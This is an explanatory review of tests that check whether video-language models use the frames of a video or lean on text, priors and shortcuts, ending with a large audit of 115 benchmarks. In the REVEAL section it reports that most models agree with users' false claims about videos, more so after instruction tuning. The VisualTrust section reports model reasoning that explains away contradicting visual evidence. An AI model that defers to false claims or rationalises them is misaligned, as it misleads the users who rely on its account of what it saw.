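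On EgoSchema, Qwen2.5-VL scored 3.5 points higher with eight captions than with the frames. With only 500 questions, that difference could easily be chance. Still, the captions clearly supplied most of the information needed to answer, since the model's blind score was 29.1%. Many EgoSchema questions are about the gist of a three-minute recording, which a few sentences can convey. Captions were a poorer substitute on MVBench, whose questions often depend on how something moves or changes.

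The share-kept formula from the blind tests also applies here. Across all 14 benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL kept (33.5 − 25.6) / (51.2 − 25.6), or about 31%, of its advantage over chance with only the question, and 66% with captions.

### How much of the 54% could be luck

Lim and colleagues' best-known result is that 54% of the questions are solvable "without visual input or temporal context" (55% in a later version of the abstract). This figure includes questions that a model can answer from one frame or from shuffled frames, so the share that needs no images at all is smaller. For example, a question about the color of the wheels on a dog's skateboard requires seeing the skateboard, but a single frame is enough.

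A question counted toward the 54% if all three models answered it correctly in at least one of the six tests. The choice of rule matters a great deal. If one correct model is enough, the share rises to 92.7%, which sounds alarming but is close to what guessing would produce. Three models in six tests make 18 attempts at each question. With four options and independent guesses, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is

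1 − (3/4)^18 ≈ 99%

The 92.7% figure therefore says almost nothing about the benchmarks. The stricter rule is much better, because three independent guesses are all correct only once in 64 times. Over six tests, the probability that this happens at least once is

1 − (63/64)^6 ≈ 9%

If 9% of the questions that the models could not really answer passed by luck, the corrected share would be (0.536 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or about 49%.

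However, models do not guess independently. They are trained on similar text and tend to favor the same wrong options, which probably explains why the looser rule gave 92.7% and not 99%. Shared guesses also make luck a bigger problem under the strict rule. If all three models guessed the same answer to a question and kept it in every test, they would all be right a quarter of the time, and the corrected share would fall to about 38%. If their shared guesses changed from test to test, even more questions would pass by luck.

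Lim and colleagues repeated the audit with other models in most of the roles, including text-only models for the three tests without pictures. Just under half of the questions (12,150) met the strict rule, and the two results overlapped by 90.0%. Independent luck could not produce so much agreement, but shared guesses could produce some of it, and so could reusing some models. The image-matching test used the same three models both times, and one video model, Eagle2.5, remained in the center-frame and shuffled-frame tests.

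The audit left 11,332 questions, on which Lim and colleagues describe most current models as close to chance. Chance was 25.6%, while GPT-4o scored 27.5%, the best open model 36.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 46.7%. The scores are low partly because removing questions that several models answer correctly, even under difficult conditions, leaves questions that similar models tend to get wrong.

Lim and colleagues compared the remaining set with 6,609 questions that three strong models had all missed, to show that they had not simply collected hard questions. The overlap was 44.6%, which is weaker evidence than it appears because the second set is smaller and could cover at most 58% of the first.

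Another of their experiments is more convincing. For 2,945 questions, they knew which part of the video contained the evidence and could give Eagle2.5 frames from that part. Its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.8% on the questions the audit had kept, but only from 78.0% to 80.8% on those it had removed. The removed questions left less room for improvement, but the model's errors on them also fell by a smaller proportion, about 13% compared with 24%. The questions the audit kept do seem to depend more on particular moments in the video.

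### Whether pictures add anything to the words

A transcript test can show that speech is enough for a question, but not whether the pictures would have been enough too. Park, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks*, separated these cases by giving GPT-4 Turbo each question with the subtitles, with the frames, and with both. They then scored how much each source contributed. For the video, the score is

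importance(video) = correct(both) − correct(subtitles only)

This score is calculated like the visual dependency gap, but with subtitles in place of a black screen. The score for subtitles swaps the roles of the video and the subtitles.

On TVQA, a set of questions about television series, GPT-4 Turbo answered 35.1% of 1,019 questions correctly regardless of which inputs it received. It could answer another 33.9% from the frames but not from the subtitles, and 22.0% from the subtitles but not from the frames. Only 2.1% required both. On AVQA, which was designed to require both sound and vision, the model answered 78.5% correctly in every condition, and only 0.6% required both. Because AVQA has no subtitles, Park and colleagues used short labels of the sound, such as "frog croaking", which often reveal the answer.

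The method undercounts questions that need both sources. With five options, a model that guesses once from the subtitles and once from the frames has a 36% chance of being right at least once, and the question would then look answerable from one source. Park and colleagues also split long clips into segments and counted an answer as correct if the model found it in any segment, which gave the model extra guesses. Still, even if the true share of questions that need both sources were twice the measured share, it would be small.

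They next tested four older models on TVQA, replacing either the subtitles or the frames with those from the wrong clip. On questions that could be answered from either source, the wrong subtitles reduced average accuracy from 84.9% to 53.4%, while the wrong frames reduced it only to 79.6%. The models evidently relied on the subtitles for these questions. Three of the four had trained on TVQA, so they may have learned to do this from the dataset. On questions that required the frames, the wrong subtitles made almost no difference, but the wrong frames lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 42.7%, which shows that the same models could use the frames when the subtitles did not help.

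Text has a larger advantage over frames in long videos. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025) tested models on entire films. Nearly all did better with only the subtitles than with only the frames, and adding frames to the subtitles gave most models no consistent benefit. But most models improved when given frames from the relevant scenes. The comparison reflects how testers sample films as well as how models use pictures, because subtitles cover every conversation in a film but a few sampled frames do not cover every scene.

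Subtitles are less useful when people rarely talk about the subject of the question. When Al-Ratrout and colleagues added dialogue to the frames in the test about characters' outfits, the accuracy of all three models they tested fell by 0.8 to 2.3 points. They limited the dialogue to 4,000 characters of text, only a few minutes of speech from an episode of about 20 minutes, so the full subtitles might have helped more.

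Developers can also write questions that require both sound and pictures. For *OmniVideoBench* (2026), annotators wrote about 2,500 questions and removed those that Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer from either one alone. They then removed or reworded those that a text-only model could answer. On the final 1,000 questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 41.5% with sound and pictures and 31.3% with pictures only. Its score without sound is low partly because the annotators had removed the questions it could answer from pictures alone. However, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which was not used in the filtering, scored only 29.5% from pictures, close to the text-only model's 27.6%.

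The best input may depend on the model. In *What Does the Model See?*, Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026) gave six open models the same videos in several forms and compared the models' labels with those of human coders. Their main dataset was 603 German-language news videos from TikTok, with labels such as whether a story involves conflict. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averages over categories, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. On seven labels that depend mainly on what a story is about, the models scored between 0.70 and 0.77 with video, and between 0.52 and 0.80 with a transcript and the on-screen text. Three models scored higher with the text and three with the video.

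Pipal and colleagues also found that models made different mistakes with text than with video, so a model given both could in principle have corrected some of them. But supplying both rarely improved much on the better one alone. News videos may favor text, since they often repeat the same information in speech, headlines and footage.

### When the words contradict the pictures

A tester can find out which source a model relies on by making the words and pictures disagree. *VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with short on-screen claims. Each video has three versions: one without a claim, one with an accurate claim, and one with a claim that gets a single fact wrong, such as saying that someone is running when the video shows them walking. The question, the answer options, and the style and timing of the text stay the same, and one wrong option matches the false claim.

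Over 5,063 cases, eleven models averaged 90.1% accuracy without a text claim, 98.5% with an accurate one and 51.9% with a false one. The false claim changed 42.8% of the answers that were correct without a claim to the option it supported, and only 0.6% to another wrong option. Guessing can't explain much of this, because with three or four options, lucky guesses would make up only about 4 to 6% of the answers that were correct without a claim. In most of the cases where the answer changed, the model could work out the answer from the pictures but followed the text when the two conflicted.

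Some of the source videos had a creator's title on screen, which Zhu and colleagues erased before adding their own text. Their experiment is therefore the closest to a controlled test of misleading titles, though a title in the picture may affect a model differently from one in the metadata. The added text also differs from a false claim in a user's prompt, because nobody asks the model to agree with it.

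The effect varied with the kind of fact. False claims about whether something happened or how it ended, such as whether an attempt succeeded, changed 72% of the correct answers. False claims about the subject of the whole video changed only 8%, probably because almost every frame contained evidence against them. Among the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 23.4% of its correct answers and Gemini 3.5 Flash 26.5%, while the other nine changed between 44 and 53%. Accuracy without a claim did not predict resistance to false claims. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 93.4%, but changed 46.8% of its correct answers.

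Zhu and colleagues also read the written reasoning of three models. When an answer changed, the model cited the claim as evidence in 75 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Some of the reasoning mentioned the conflicting pictures, but in 86% of those passages the model explained the conflict away, for example by deciding that an object must be something else. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but a reader who relied on it would get a false account of what the video shows.

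Trusting on-screen text is often sensible because most of it is true. Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Text Hijacks Vision* that text in existing benchmarks mostly agrees with the pictures, so a model that repeats it will score well. Their benchmark adds matching or contradictory text to every frame. In one example, the video shows a person securing wooden beams, the text says the person is cutting metal, and a model answers "cutting metal".

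Speech can mislead models in the same way. In the hardest kind of conflict in *C³PO* (2026), a voice confidently gives the wrong cause for an event visible in the video. Models did much better when the speech included a warning, such as that a ruler in the picture was only illustrative. Across ten models, 86 to 95% of failures came from following one source and ignoring the rest.

Models sometimes follow the pictures instead of the words or the sound. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes tests in which models received videos paired with unrelated sound and answered questions about the pictures or the sound. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was about as accurate as before on questions about the pictures, but its accuracy on questions about the sound fell to between 1 and 4%. Two other models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VideoLLaMA2, did worse on both kinds of question. In similar tests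 for *AVI-Bench* (2026), most models improved when the researchers removed the conflicting sound or picture, so at least some of the errors came from the conflict and not from an inability to see or hear.

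## Single frames, shuffled frames and altered videos

Blind tests and transcript tests remove all the frames. Other tests keep some or all of them but remove or change more specific information. Suppose a clip shows someone closing a door, and the question is whether the person opened or closed it. A single frame shows only what the scene looks like at one moment. Shuffled frames show the door both open and shut, but don't reliably show which came first. In a reversed clip the door opens, so a model that relies on the frames should change its answer.

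### One well-chosen frame

Researchers in action recognition had known for years that one frame was enough to identify the action in many of their datasets, since a swimming pool is a strong clue that the action is diving. In *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022) asked whether the same was true of question answering. A random frame is a weak test because it may be blurred or show nothing relevant, so they trained a small network, the atemporal probe, to find the most useful frame.

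The probe relies on CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into vectors that a program can compare. For each question, software draws a few frames at random, and CLIP converts each one into a vector separately. The probe then scores these vectors using the text of the question, without information about the frames' order or timing. It keeps only the vector of the highest-scoring frame and picks the answer option with the most similar text vector, so the answer can't combine what two frames show. CLIP stays fixed during training, so the probe learns only which frame to choose.

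The probe nevertheless beat the best video models of the time on two of three benchmarks. On MSR-VTT-MC, where a model picks which of five captions fits a short clip, the probe scored 93.2%, compared with 92.1% for the best earlier model. On How2QA, a benchmark of instructional videos, it scored 65.1% against 60.9%. Some How2QA questions ask a model to count items across a video, but one frame showing enough of the items was often sufficient. On NExT-QA, designed to test causes and sequences, the probe scored 49.2%, compared with 49.7% for a model that processed the whole video.

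These figures estimate what one well-chosen frame can provide. The probe had to process several frames to choose that one. A random frame gave only 50.1% on How2QA, 15 points less than the probe's choice.

Buch and colleagues also used the agreement and confidence of several probes to identify the NExT-QA questions that could not be answered from a single frame. The probe scored 20.2% on this subset, about chance, as expected because its failures defined the subset. The full-video model scored 44.1%, a lead of 24 points, although the two had differed by only half a point on the whole benchmark.

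Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022), in *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, trained a model called Singularity on one random frame from each video at every training step. For question answering at test time, it received 12 frames together, so it could collect objects and settings from different moments, but its training had given it no chance to learn how one frame follows another. It scored 43.1% on ActivityNet-QA, compared with 41.4% for the best earlier model in their comparison. On MSRVTT-QA it was slightly behind, at 43.5% against 44.3%.

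Lei and colleagues concluded that popular datasets mostly reward recognition of objects and scenes. They proposed two search tasks based on clips of simple actions with everyday objects. In one, the search text names both the action and the object. The other leaves out the object's name, so recognizing the keys in a clip doesn't help a model match it to "throwing [something] in the air and catching it".

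### Questions that require the order of frames

The 2022 experiments used fairly small models trained for each dataset. In *Lost in Time*, Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in general-purpose models. They tested MVBench and then built an alternative, TVBench. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the open model Tarsier-34B.

| Input | MVBench, Gemini | MVBench, Tarsier | TVBench, Gemini | TVBench, Tarsier |
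|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 27.3% | 27.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Text only | 38.2% | 35.7% | 33.6% | 34.4% |
| One random frame | 48.5% | 45.1% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| Shuffled frames | 56.8% | 61.2% | 36.1% | 38.0% |
| Reversed frames | 53.1% | 67.7% | 27.0% | 27.2% |
| Original video | 60.5% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 55.5% |

On MVBench, Tarsier scored the same whether the videos ran forward or backward. On TVBench, shuffling removed most of its advantage over chance.

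The difference comes from how Cores and colleagues wrote the TVBench questions. In a scene-change question, the wrong options use only places that appear in the video, so the choice is between "from A to B" and "from B to A". A wrong option in MVBench might name a gym that never appears. MVBench also asks what entertaining thing a dog did, but only one option mentions a dog. The TVBench equivalent asks whether the amusing part comes at the beginning, middle or end. TVBench uses fixed templates instead of wording generated by a language model, and several of its tasks use the same set of options for every question, with each option correct equally often. People answered 94.8% of the TVBench questions correctly.

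The results for reversed videos are more informative than those for shuffled ones. A model may do badly on shuffled frames because the input is strange, even if it normally makes little use of order, but that confusion would leave it near chance. Tarsier fell far below chance when the clips ran backward. Its accuracy dropped from 48.3% to 4.3% on four-option questions about which way an object moves, and from 84.4% to 19.1% on questions with two opposite actions as options. Cores and colleagues scored the answers against the original videos, so a model that correctly reported the reversed motion was marked wrong. The very low scores are therefore good evidence that Tarsier was using the order of the frames.

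A shuffle test reveals nothing about tasks on which the model is already guessing. With the original videos, Tarsier scored 24.5% on TVBench's questions about sequences in first-person footage, where chance is 25%, and 32.1% on tracking objects as they change places, where chance is 33%.

Later researchers sorted individual questions instead of judging whole benchmarks. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) divides questions into those a language model can answer without the video, those a video model can still answer when the frames are shuffled, and those that depend on frame order. Developers can then report a separate score for each group. As in other audits of this kind, however, the labels depend on the models used to sort the questions and can reflect lucky guesses.

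### From a black screen to the full video

*Accuracy Without Grounding*, which introduced the visual dependency gap, also breaks that gap into three steps by testing models under four conditions: a black screen, one frame repeated for the length of the video, all the sampled frames in random order, and the same frames in their original order. The difference between the first two conditions measures what appearance adds, the difference between the second and third measures what a variety of frames adds, and the difference between the last two measures what order adds. Jae Joong Lee ran the test with sixteen open models on 600 Video-MME questions.

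| Model | Black screen | One frame | Shuffled frames | Original video | Added by order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35.1% | 44.3% | 62.8% | 63.8% | 1.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 31.2% | 42.0% | 57.5% | 58.3% | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.3% | 42.5% | 57.2% | 63.0% | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.7% | 48.2% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.7% | 48.8% | 52.2% | 51.4% | −0.8 |
| Average of all sixteen | 35.8% | 42.8% | 53.1% | 55.4% | 2.3 |

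Showing the video instead of a black screen adds 19.6 points on average. Of these, 10.2 come from variety, 7.1 from appearance and 2.3 from order. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore comes from the relevant thing appearing somewhere in the video.

Lee's conclusion that no current architecture uses temporal order at the experiment's sampling rate is stronger than the table supports. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 47 more of the 600 questions correctly with the frames in order than with them shuffled. Even if shuffling had changed the result on 240 questions, a net difference of 47 would be about three times what random variation typically produces.

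The benchmark also limits how much frame order could matter. Lee chose 100 questions from each of six types. These include recognizing objects and reading on-screen text, and frame order doesn't help with reading a sign.

The ladder used one frame every four seconds, too few to capture most motion. Lee also tested higher rates, up to 24 frames per second, but only on the 100 temporal reasoning questions and only to compare the original video with a black screen. The gap between the two barely changed with the frame rate, so missing frames do not explain why some models gain so little from the video on these questions. Lee did not test shuffled frames at the higher rates, so it is unknown whether frame order would help more there.

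TempCompass, another benchmark, asks about actions, speed, direction, attribute changes and the order of events, mostly in short clips. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, found that restoring the order of shuffled frames added an average of 17 points for three versions of the open model Molmo2 and 15 points for two versions of Qwen3-VL. The gain depended heavily on the type of question. It was 37 points in both families for questions about attribute changes, such as a color that shifts, but only one point for questions about which action is taking place.

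Questions about speed fall between these cases. Scores were 11 points higher with the full video than with one frame, but shuffling the frames lowered Molmo2's score by only five points and Qwen3-VL's by one. A model apparently needs several frames to judge speed but can manage when they are out of order.

A single-frame test can make frame order seem less important than it is. Rahman used the first frame, which often shows what happened first. On TempCompass questions about the order of events, Qwen3-VL scored nine points higher with that frame alone than with all the frames shuffled.

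When shuffling makes no difference, either the questions do not require order or the model ignores it. Comparing the same model on two benchmarks helps separate these explanations. Qwen3-VL-8B did no worse on Lee's Video-MME questions when the frames were shuffled, but Rahman found that its model family loses a good deal on TempCompass. The model can evidently use order, so the Video-MME questions probably explain much of the difference. Sampling may also contribute, since Qwen3-VL received about ten frames from a typical TempCompass clip, much closer together than one every four seconds.

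### Order from position codes

A model that uses order can get it from more than one source. One is the position code, a number attached to each token that marks its place in the sequence. In a normal video, the position codes and the frames give the same order, so a tester can't tell which the model relies on. Shuffling the frames does not help, because the model then receives a scrambled sequence whichever it uses.

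In *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) reversed the frames but let each frame keep its original position code. This badly damaged performance in the models they tested, while removing the position codes beyond the first layer of the network made little difference. They inferred that the models depend little on position codes for order. According to Rahman, they attributed the models' sensitivity to order to causal attention, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it.

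Rahman marked every answer twice, once against what happens in the forward video and once against what happens in the reversed one, because a fall in accuracy does not show whether a model followed the reversed frames or was confused by the conflict. If a background turns from pink to blue in the original, a model that relies on the reversed frames should answer "from blue to pink", and one that relies on the codes should answer "from pink to blue". A confused model should give neither answer consistently.

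The table shows the results for TVBench questions about the direction of movement, where chance is 25%. In the first column, frames and codes were both reversed, which makes an ordinary backward video. In the other two, only the frames were reversed.

| Model | Backward video: reversed answer | Conflict: reversed answer | Conflict: forward answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63% | 61% | 6% |
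| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2-4B | 65% | 5% | 62% |
| Molmo2-8B | 60% | 8% | 67% |

Qwen3-VL described the movement according to the frames, whereas Molmo2 followed the codes, and changing the codes alone reversed its description. The models differed in the same way on questions about scene changes. On TempCompass, the two model families gain almost the same amount from seeing a full video instead of a single frame, so neither their scores nor the usual checks would have revealed this difference.

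The Molmo2 result is less serious than it sounds. The model's video tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so it relies almost entirely on position codes to determine the order of frames. Reversed frames that keep their original codes are therefore nearly the same input as the forward video, and the forward answer is expected. When the codes matched the reversed frames, Molmo2 gave the reversed answer at well over twice the rate of chance, which counts as watching by the counterfactual standard. Its reliance on codes would cause errors if software attached the wrong positions to frames, but a user who uploads an ordinary file is unlikely to encounter this.

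Many benchmarks have no answer key for reversed videos. For these, Rahman proposes a simpler screen that subtracts accuracy under the conflict from normal accuracy. Qwen3-VL lost 24 to 55 points on TVBench's five temporal tasks, while Molmo2 lost at most eight, except on one task, where the larger version lost 14. A small loss could mean that the model uses the codes or that it ignores order. To tell which, the tester must also play the video backward with matching codes and see whether the answers change.

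The method requires access to a model's internals, so it can't be used on Gemini or GPT models. All the models in the experiment had fewer than ten billion parameters. A third family, PerceptionLM, fell between the other two, so the choice between frames and codes is a matter of degree.

### Reversed clips and usual events

A reversed clip shows events that contradict what usually happens. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a reversed recording of a burning candle. The wax rises and the candle re-forms, but the model describes a candle melting normally.

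Rahman used 95 reversed clips from TempCompass to measure how common such errors are, this time without altering the position codes. Seven models scored 19 to 33 points lower on these clips than on the forward originals. For six of the seven, 59 to 75% of the errors were the answer that fits the forward clip, about twice the share that random errors would produce. One clip was a construction time-lapse played in reverse, so it showed a demolition, but models answered that the building was "being constructed".

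The models still answered 46 to 57% of the questions about reversed clips correctly, so their clear bias toward the normal direction of events often did not determine the answer. The questions were also multiple-choice, so the unusual answer was one of the options. A model that has to describe the candle in its own words isn't shown that answer.

### REVEAL's five tests

The reversed clips belong to one of five tests in REVEAL, a benchmark by Sethuraman and colleagues. Each test includes material that a model should get wrong if it relies on habit, wording or a single frame. Sethuraman's team tested six models, and five people answered the questions for comparison. The table gives the main results for three of the models.

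| Test | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a user's false claim | 89.6% | 78.9% | 48.1% | 38.6% |
| Order of steps in re-cut cooking videos | 94.9% | 69.1% | 24.5% | 16.0% |
| The same questions with a blank video | 100% | 8.5% | 22.0% | 14.9% |
| Noticing anomalies visible in a frame | 93.0% | 91.3% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Noticing anomalies in time | 97.0% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 2.8% |
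| Summarizing a video with a step removed | 78% | 38% | 32% | 25% |

Software made the re-cut videos by rearranging the labeled steps of cooking recordings, so a dish might be served before anyone cooked it. The model had to say which step came first, which came last, or what the whole sequence was, based on the order on screen even though it made no sense as a recipe. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this fairly well, but none of the other five models reached 25%.

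In 55 to 68% of their errors on the re-cut and blank videos, the models chose the answer that the usual order of cooking would suggest. If a question had three wrong options, a model picking among them at random would choose that one a third of the time. The models were evidently relying on their knowledge of familiar recipes.

When the cooking video was blank, the correct answer was that it was blank. Gemini did worst of the six models on this test, although it was by far the best on the re-cut videos. A model may use the frames when it has them but fail to detect when they are missing. The blank-video scores are less reliable than the others. GPT-5-nano scored 22.0% in the February version of the paper but 56.3% in the workshop version that Sethuraman and colleagues published later in 2026. Open models also received shorter blank videos than closed models, and longer blank videos lowered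 scores.

In the test of false claims, the user says they are a video expert, describes something that did not happen, and asks whether it is true. The claim might swap two actions, reverse a process such as pouring, replace an action with a similar one, or change a detail such as the material of a table. Every model except Gemini accepted more than half of the claims, which is worse than guessing at random, although GPT-5-nano was close to an even split. The score counts only false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would get 100%. A complete test would also score true claims, to check that the model can tell the two apart.

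The workshop version compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow users' requests. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 37.8% of false claims before this training and 29.1% after. Qwen2-VL-2B's rate fell from 32.4% to 25.7%. Training a model to be helpful may therefore make it more likely to accept a user's account of a video.

The wording of a question alone can also make the video almost irrelevant. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a question that contained a full omelet recipe and asked for the last action. They replaced the video with random noise and measured how much the probabilities of the model's next word changed, using KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 1.98 for a neutral question and 0.10 for the question with the recipe.

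The anomaly test used home videos with added errors. Some errors were visible in a single frame, such as an unnatural tint or an inserted object. Others could only be detected by comparing moments, such as a five-second stretch played in random order or a cut that removed at least eight seconds. All models were much worse at detecting the second kind. But cuts are normal in edited videos, and a model might detect one without classifying it as an anomaly. The summaries of videos with a missing step are better evidence, because a model that included the missing step described something the video didn't show.

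### Information spread across frames

Another REVEAL test covers most of each frame. It replaces each frame with four copies, each with black strips over three-quarters of the picture and a different quarter visible. At 96 frames per second, the copies blend together and people see the whole scene. On NExT-QA questions about sequences, people scored 95% with the normal clips and 92% with the covered ones. Gemini's score fell from 80% to 40%, and from 74% to 8% when it could also choose "cannot answer".

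Sethuraman and colleagues interpret this as a failure to combine evidence across frames, but much of it may come from sampling. NExT-QA clips average 44 seconds, or about 4,200 frames at this speed, and the open models received 64 of them. Gemini received 24 frames per second, or one in four. If the strips always appeared in the same order, Gemini would have received the same quarter of the picture each time.

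With no option to abstain, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 6% and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B scored 2% on covered clips, well below the 20% expected from random choice among NExT-QA's five options. As with the Video-MME blind test, scores this low could result from refusals or from answers that the grading program did not recognize.

*Time Blindness*, by Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, introduces SpookyBench, a benchmark of videos in which every frame looks like noise and a shape or word appears only in how the noise changes. People recognized the content over 98% of the time, while leading models never did. Because no single frame reveals the content, the benchmark is a very pure test of perceiving change. However, sampling only a few frames could destroy the pattern before it reaches the language model, so the result does not show which part of the system failed.

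The last REVEAL test asks about camera movement. Gemini correctly identified each of six simple movements, such as a pan to the left, 22 to 26% of the time. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, and people scored 98%. In real driving footage, Gemini detected 24 of 118 lane changes.

To find out where the information is lost, the workshop version trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen models. A classifier choosing among four camera movements from the vision encoder's output was right 39.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Most of the information was therefore missing before it reached the language model. A classifier for whether a clip ran forward or backward, where chance was 50%, was right 73.1% of the time at the encoder and 67.9% in an early layer of the language model, but only 51 to 53% in late layers.

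Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that the model encodes a clip's direction but that its expectations later override it. That is plausible, but the late layers may still encode the direction in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. Rahman's classifiers for recovering each frame's position did better on the middle layers of Qwen3-VL than on the early ones. The two results are compatible, because recovering a frame's position is a different task from detecting that an event runs backward.

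All six models in the February test date from 2025 or earlier. Newer systems may not fail in the same way, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was already 45 points ahead of the next model on the re-cut cooking videos.

### Pairs of nearly identical videos

Altered videos can show whether a model ignores order or the question does not need it, because the right answer changes with the order of the frames. But people seldom ask about striped frames or candles that grow, and a model that fails on these videos may not fail on ordinary footage. Rahman gives the same caution about the test that puts frames in conflict with position codes, which is a diagnostic and does not estimate how often models fail in normal use.

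Pairs of realistic videos avoid some of this problem. The tester finds or makes two nearly identical videos that differ in one respect, and asks the same question about both. One video might show a person opening a door and the other the same person closing it. The answer options and most of what a single frame shows are also the same, so a model has to use the difference to get both answers right. This method applies the principle of the paired images from 2017 to changes over time.

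*TimeBlind* (2026) uses such pairs to test 11 kinds of temporal distinction. Some pairs are based on Allen's interval algebra, which lists the 13 ways two events can relate in time. For example, one event can end before the other starts, end exactly when it starts, overlap it, or take place entirely within it. Earlier benchmarks mostly tested only which event came first. *TimeBlind* evaluates over 20 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. MVP, a benchmark of minimal video pairs, uses the same design.

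The scoring matters as much as the videos. Suppose every question has two options and the correct answer differs between the two videos. A model that always answers "opening" gets 50% of the individual questions right. If it earns credit only when both answers in a pair are right, it scores zero. A model that guesses at random and separately for each video gets both right with probability

1/2 × 1/2 = 25%

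Joint scoring therefore lowers chance accuracy from 50% to 25% and gives no credit at all for a fixed preference.

Joint scoring also changes how high an ordinary score looks. Suppose a model tells the two videos apart in a share p of the pairs and gives the same answer to both videos in the rest. Its ordinary accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2, and its joint accuracy is p. With p at 40%, it scores 70% ordinarily and 40% jointly. If it instead guessed at random for each video in the remaining pairs, it would still score 70% ordinarily but 55% jointly. Reporting both figures helps to distinguish a model that falls back on a fixed expectation from one that guesses.

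A low joint score can still have several causes. The sampled frames may have missed the moment when the videos differ, or the model may have received that moment and failed to recognize it. A tester can check the first possibility by supplying more frames from that part of the video. If the two videos contain the same frames in different orders, the tester can also shuffle the frames as a check, since a model should then be unable to tell the videos apart.

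## Auditing whole benchmarks: options, repeated questions and repairs

Each test described so far removes or alters one source of information, usually on a few benchmarks. In October 2026, Song and colleagues ran the same set of such tests on 115 multiple-choice benchmarks, which shows how widespread each shortcut is. They then built a new benchmark, Video-Index, from questions that passed the tests.

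### Five levels of attack

Song and colleagues treat each test as an attack that uses a model or program to score well without the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. The attacks form five levels of increasing access. For most benchmarks, they used a sample of about 300 questions.

| Level | Attackers | Benchmarks that first break here |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A program picks the position that is most often correct; Claude Opus 5 reads only the options | 17 |
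| Question | Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read the question and options | 13 |
| Other questions | Programs copy or learn from the answers to other questions in the benchmark | 5 |
| One frame or captions | Gemini 3.5 Flash receives one frame; Claude Opus 5 reads captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Disturbed video | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B receive shuffled frames, or frames from a tenth of the video | 15 |
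| Unbroken | | 38 |

The exploitability of a benchmark at a given level is the largest margin over chance that any attacker has reached by then:

exploitability = accuracy of the best attacker − chance accuracy

A benchmark breaks at the first level where

exploitability ≥ reference accuracy − chance accuracy − 5 points

The reference accuracy normally comes from Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames in order. A benchmark breaks when an attacker's accuracy comes within five points of the reference. On MVBench, for example, the reference was 68.9% and chance was 28.7%, so an attacker had to beat chance by 35.2 points. The best margin over chance was 18 points with the question, 34 with one frame or captions, and 37 with disturbed video, so MVBench broke at the last level.

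Thirty-five benchmarks broke before the attackers received any frames, and 38 survived every level. Among the other benchmarks that recur in this literature, the Perception Test survived, EgoSchema and Video-MME broke at the last level, and NExT-QA, LVBench and *Video-MME-v2* broke when the attackers received one frame or captions.

### Breaks that do not indicate a shortcut

A benchmark breaks trivially if the reference model is close to chance. On HourVideo, a benchmark of hour-long videos, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 21.2%, where chance is 20%. An attacker needs a margin over chance of 21.2 − 20 − 5 = −3.8 points, so it can break the benchmark even if it does worse than random guessing. HourVideo counts as broken on its options alone, although they raised accuracy by only about three points. The result shows that the questions were too hard for the reference model. On five of the 17 benchmarks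 that broke at the option level, the reference model scored within five points of chance or below it.

Some other benchmarks break because the attacker is a stronger model than the reference. Claude Opus 5 often beats Gemini 3.5 Flash when both receive 32 frames, so it can sometimes match Gemini's score from captions even if the captions lose a good deal of information. When Song and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 as the reference, 48 benchmarks survived instead of 38, and 31 broke before the attacker received any frames instead of 35. Changing the five-point tolerance had an even larger effect. With a tolerance of three points, 45 benchmarks survived, and with eight points only 19 did.

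The last level also includes attacks unrelated to the stated purpose of many benchmarks. On the 51 benchmarks where both disturbances were available, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled and 78% when they received only a tenth of the video. But a question about the color of a car should still be answerable after shuffling. None of the 15 benchmarks that broke at this level mainly tests temporal abilities. In a recount that used only attacks relevant to each benchmark's stated purpose, 53 survived and 29 broke before the model saw any frames.

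The shuffling result is more worrying for the 15 benchmarks whose papers claim to test temporal reasoning. On six of them, accuracy after shuffling was still over 90% of its original level.

Of the 89 benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, 34% broke before the model was shown any frames, compared with 19% of the 26 older ones. With so few older benchmarks, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The evidence for a difference is somewhat stronger for breaks that came from the question or from other questions, since 17 of those 18 were in newer benchmarks. Song and colleagues suggest the cause is that developers now use language models to write or refine questions and answers.

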